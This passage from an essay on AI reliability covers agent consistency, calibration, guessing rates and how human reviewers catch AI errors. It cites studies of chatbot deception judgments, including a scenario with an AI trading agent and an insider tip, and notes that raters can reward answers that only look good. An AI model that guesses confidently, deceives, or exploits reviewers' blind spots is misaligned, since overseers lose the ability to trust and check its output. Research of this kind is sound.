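Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model, including the newest. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words wherever the model allowed it, so much of the variation came from sources users can't see, such as how busy the provider's servers were. The amount of computing an agent used on the same task also varied widely from run to run, so effort can change even when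 nobody changes the setting.

The agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, but rewording the instructions made many of them do worse, though it would trouble few human workers.

These findings are compatible with the clustering in the puzzle experiment. On the 145 puzzles where Qwen went wrong, it gave an average of about four usable wrong answers in ten attempts. Errors are more likely on some tasks than others, but whether one happens on a particular attempt partly depends on chance.

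### Confidence and guessing

The essay's remaining claim is that an LLM sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested a version of this by asking each agent, after a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded.

They measured calibration by sorting the tasks into groups with similar stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the results:

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*a* − *c*|

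The sum is over the groups, where *n* is the number of tasks in a group, *a* is the share that succeeded, *c* is the average stated confidence, and *N* is the total number of tasks. If an agent reports 90% confidence on 50 tasks and completes 35 of them, then reports 60% on another 50 and completes 30, it was 20 points too confident on the first half, and its confidence matched its success rate on the second. Its calibration is therefore 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0), or 0.9.

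Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful warning. An agent that reports 70% confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 70 of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the 30 failures as for the successes. To test whether confidence separates the two, the researchers measured discrimination. They paired every success with every failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success.

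Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Schneier and Sanders' complaint is mainly about discrimination, so it still largely holds on open-ended tasks like GAIA's, even though models now judge their overall success rate better.

The agents stated their confidence as a number because someone asked them to, and a user who reads only an agent's ordinary prose may still get the even, assured tone that the essay describes. Faulty tests can also make agents look overconfident, because a correct, confident answer counts as a mistake when the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and calibration scores were markedly better without those tasks.

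The plainest warning a model can give is the answer "I don't know." In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count it as reliable behavior when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or passes the case to a person. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions with open answers, to measure how often models abstain. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists separate scores for accuracy and "hallucination rate". The second is really a guessing rate. Of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

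Guessing rates differ widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48%.

The rates also change quickly, as the moving-target objection would predict. When the test was new, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The guessing rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. It is no longer true that LLMs never admit ignorance, but how often they do depends heavily on the model.

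A model with a lower guessing rate can still give more false answers. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, 6% of its responses are false. If a model answers 40% correctly and guesses on 15% of the rest, 9% are false. Accuracy needs its own score because a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero.

Abstention is also different from calibration. A model that answers every question has a guessing rate of 100%, but it could still be perfectly calibrated if its confidence always matched its accuracy, so that answers it gave with 30% confidence were right 30% of the time. Another model could decline most of the questions it doesn't know the answer to and still state its few wrong answers with complete confidence. A reviewer could tell from its refusals which questions still need an answer, but not which of its answers are wrong.

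## Which checks catch AI errors?

If neither a model's tone nor its refusals show which answers are wrong, a person has to choose which ones to check. People tend to choose as they would with a colleague's work, based on what they have seen the colleague get right or wrong.

### Why people look in the wrong places

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing an LLM's answer to one question changes what people expect of it on another. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an LLM would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They left it unchanged for most random pairs of questions. Their revisions followed patterns regular enough for a small language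 model to predict. This model predicted that people would often change their expectations about metabolism questions after seeing a wrong answer about chemistry, but would rarely change their expectations about arithmetic after seeing a right answer about a TV sitcom.

These expectations affect what people use a model for, so Vafa and colleagues include them in their measure of how well a model does:

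deployed performance = Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

The sum is over all questions. For a model *f* and a question *x*, *t* is 1 if the model's answer *f*(*x*) is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *h* is the share of the model's work that question makes up. A benchmark fixes these shares in advance, but in practice users set them after seeing some of what the model can do.

Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users of the weaker model soon notice its limits and ask it only arithmetic questions, so its deployed performance is 1. Users of the stronger model see it handle multivariable calculus and assume it can do all mathematics. If they divide their questions equally among the three topics, its deployed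 performance is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. The stronger model is at least as good on every question, yet it gets a third of its users' questions wrong. A reviewer who made the same assumption as those users would check the multivariable answers and skip the single-variable ones, where all the errors are.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 ranked first at matching expectations when users would rely on a model at 50% confidence, and last when they required 99%. The ranking at 99% means little, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer models have also long since replaced all eight, so the survey is more useful as evidence about people than about models.

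Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people assume AI struggles with the same problems people do. In their study, ChatGPT's success on mathematics problems was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both hard and easy problems, while the person solved 23% of the hard ones and 78% of the easy ones, so the best policy was to give the AI the hard problems and the person the easy ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it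 as a "black box". Making software seem less like a person may therefore help users notice where it fails.

A more recent experiment found less resistance to odd error patterns. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

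Anthis and colleagues suggest that users mind unfamiliar errors less when they can learn the pattern. Calculators, for example, are nothing like people, yet everyone knows what they can do. But the pattern in this experiment was unusually easy to learn because all the errors were at one end of the range.

### When people and models miss different things

Schneier and Sanders treat the difference between human and AI errors as a problem for checking. The difference can also help, because a checker who makes the same mistakes as the author will find none of them. A check's usefulness therefore depends on error overlap, which is how often two judges are wrong about the same items.

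*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judgments on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which statements about a culture were true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters and treated the most common answer among three raters as a human committee's answer. The table compares the committees with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the raters had no help from AI.

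| Share of all questions | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

The committees were right on 62.5% of all questions, but on 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, the two rates would have been the same. The overlap was therefore large, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone, but far from complete. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the overlap was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

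Some of the differences were regular enough to guide a reviewer. On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe requests that people accepted. Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe requests that people refused. The questions about culture usually had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, people were right in 96 of the 119 cases where only one side was right. When it marked just one, people were right in 20 of 153 such cases. A reviewer could treat several marked answers as a warning sign without knowing anything about the culture.

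But such patterns may not carry over to other work. Shi and colleagues gave an LLM rules from an earlier study about which questions people answer better, and had it decide whether a person or an AI should answer each new question. On average, its choices were no better than always using the AI.

People often check AI output with an AI answer already in front of them. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, with short reasons, while Gemini split the question into parts and filled in answers where its confidence was high. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's.

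Despite that stability, committees became much worse at catching the models' errors. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, committees with its help were right only 20.6% of the time, down from 36.7% without it. On the questions Gemini got wrong, its help lowered their accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. Committees improved on the questions the models got right, by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, but those questions had no AI errors to catch. In one case, an AI trading agent told its manager about an insider tip, and all three unaided raters correctly judged the message not deceptive. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

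The researchers also tried to choose automatically between the human's answer and the AI's, for example by taking the more confident one. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 73% of comparisons, which is well above chance but too low for choosing reliably.

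Shi and colleagues left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so their error rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work. They also ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. Worse advice may explain another part, because the assisting models could not search the web on two datasets where the comparison models could.

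Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgment before showing them any advice, or showing them the evidence a model found but not its verdict. They did not test either method, but both would make the person's judgment more independent of the model's. Double-entry bookkeeping relies on the same principle, because if a clerk copied the second entry from the first, the books would balance even when the first was wrong.

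### Asking the same question again

The case for repeated asking rests on independence too. When each answer has a separate 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five fails only if at least three are wrong. On questions with two options, the chance of that is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If the model always misses the same 20% of questions, the majority answer is still wrong 20% of the time. If half of its errors are random and half recur on the same questions, the majority answer is wrong about 11% of the time.

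On questions a model usually gets wrong, asking several times and taking the majority answer makes an error more likely. If each attempt has a 60% chance of error, the majority of five has a 68% chance, because voting favors the answer the model tends to give.

Repetition therefore helps most when outcome consistency is low, as it was for every agent in the reliability tests on τ-bench and GAIA. Inconsistency makes those agents hard to rely on, but it also allows a vote across repeated runs to correct their errors.

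Asking an AI the same question repeatedly can still leave many errors. Shi and colleagues took each model's most common answer from five attempts, and Sonnet was still wrong on about a third of the questions. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the human committee was right, and Gemini did so in 18.

A split among Sonnet's five answers can show that an answer is doubtful, but not whether to rely on Sonnet or the committee. When Sonnet's answers were split on the culture questions, only the committee was right in 33 cases and only Sonnet in 17. When they were split on a set of reasoning puzzles, only Sonnet was right in 17 cases and only the committee in 11.

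These attempts all used the same wording, whereas Schneier and Sanders recommend varying it. Repeating a question word for word averages out random variation in the answers, but not errors caused by the wording. If a model misreads a double negative, it may misread it five times. Rewording the question may reveal the mistake by producing a different answer. But careless rewording can change what the question means, in which case the answers should differ.

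Asking a question in several different wordings probably removes some errors that repeating it verbatim leaves, since many agents in the reliability tests did worse when researchers rephrased their instructions. The number removed will depend on the task. An office could measure this by comparing five identical requests with five reworded ones on questions with known answers.

### Checking by the same model or another one

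Asking a model to review its own answer works best when judging the answer is easier than producing it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write lines that fit it. When the researchers asked whether its lines rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not, so a second request would have caught the error.

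Models have trouble predicting which tasks they will fail. GPT-5 did barely better than chance, according to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*. A system that double-checks only the questions a model rates as hard would therefore miss many of its errors, so checking every answer is safer.

A second model's errors differ from the first model's, but less than a person's do. On the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, Gemini and the human committees were almost equally accurate, at 64.9% and 64.6%. But the paper's figures imply that Gemini was right on only about 24% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, while the committees were right on about 37%. A checker's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how many errors it will catch.

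The comparison uses separate answers to the same question. A model that read Sonnet's reasoning might do better if it spotted a faulty step, or worse if it accepted one that seemed persuasive. Sonnet and Gemini also come from different companies. The errors of two versions of one model would probably overlap more, as they did for the configurations of GPT-OSS in the puzzle study. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person who has not seen its answer.

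### Whether AI should make more human-like mistakes

Mancoridis and colleagues provide the best argument for training models to make mistakes like people's. An exam works even though it covers a tiny fraction of what a student should know, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the error. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept.

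A keystone is a valid test for an LLM only if LLMs misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they were then asked to produce an example of it and to edit one, and they failed 40% of the time on each task. When they judged whether an example fit the concept, they made more than half as many errors as they would have made by guessing.

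The rates are out of date because they come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The argument also assumes that people who can define a concept can use it, which is not true of every student. Its logic still applies to newer models, and it qualifies Google DeepMind's view that testing should work as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. A high score on a random sample of the actual work predicts performance on more of that work, whatever errors a model makes, but a high score on a professional examination supports a conclusion about other tasks only if the model's misunderstandings resemble a human candidate's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly argues that researchers have spent years learning why people's answers may be inaccurate, and that they need different measures of error when they use LLMs in place of research participants.

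Human-like mistakes would make examinations more informative but could make human review less effective. If Sonnet had kept its 65.3% accuracy but erred only where the human committees also erred, the committees would have corrected none of its mistakes. Anthis and colleagues similarly note that a person and an AI with the same knowledge may do no better together than either would alone.

Plausible errors are also harder to notice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that whether an overseer catches an error depends on how detectable it is as well as on the overseer's ability. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that fluent answers tempt people to skip verification.

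In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. They tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant. One prompt asked about a UNESCO charter that did not exist. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes as if it existed, and none of the three academics reported the contradiction.

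Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people find fewer errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. Their qualitative evidence shows that informed readers miss plausible errors. But they did not compare plausible errors with absurd ones, so the evidence does not show how many more absurd ones those readers would have caught.

A field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux compared more reasonable AI mistakes with stranger ones, though it measured trust, not detection. They showed parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. In their hypothetical example of the difference, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be useless but understandable, while a recommendation for baby food would be useless and strange. Other parents had rated the answers equally useless, but 49% of participants who saw the more reasonable kind of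 mistake later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind.

Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an overreaction, because the chatbot was usually right. That is a fair criticism if someone is deciding whether to adopt the chatbot, but the extra suspicion is useful when checking its answers. An error that looks reasonable doesn't prompt that suspicion.

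Readers find unintelligible mistakes most easily, so penalizing them more heavily, as Schneier and Sanders propose, could remove those errors and leave the ones readers miss. Training on human approval carries a related risk because raters may reward answers that only look good. The proposal makes more sense when no one reads the output and the main safeguard is testing beforehand.

Models could also become more predictable without becoming more human. If a model always failed at one identifiable kind of task that no person would fail, it would be easy to supervise, and its errors would still differ from its reviewers'. Anthis and colleagues propose testing how people respond to such error patterns by separately varying how easy the patterns are to learn and how difficult the tasks are.
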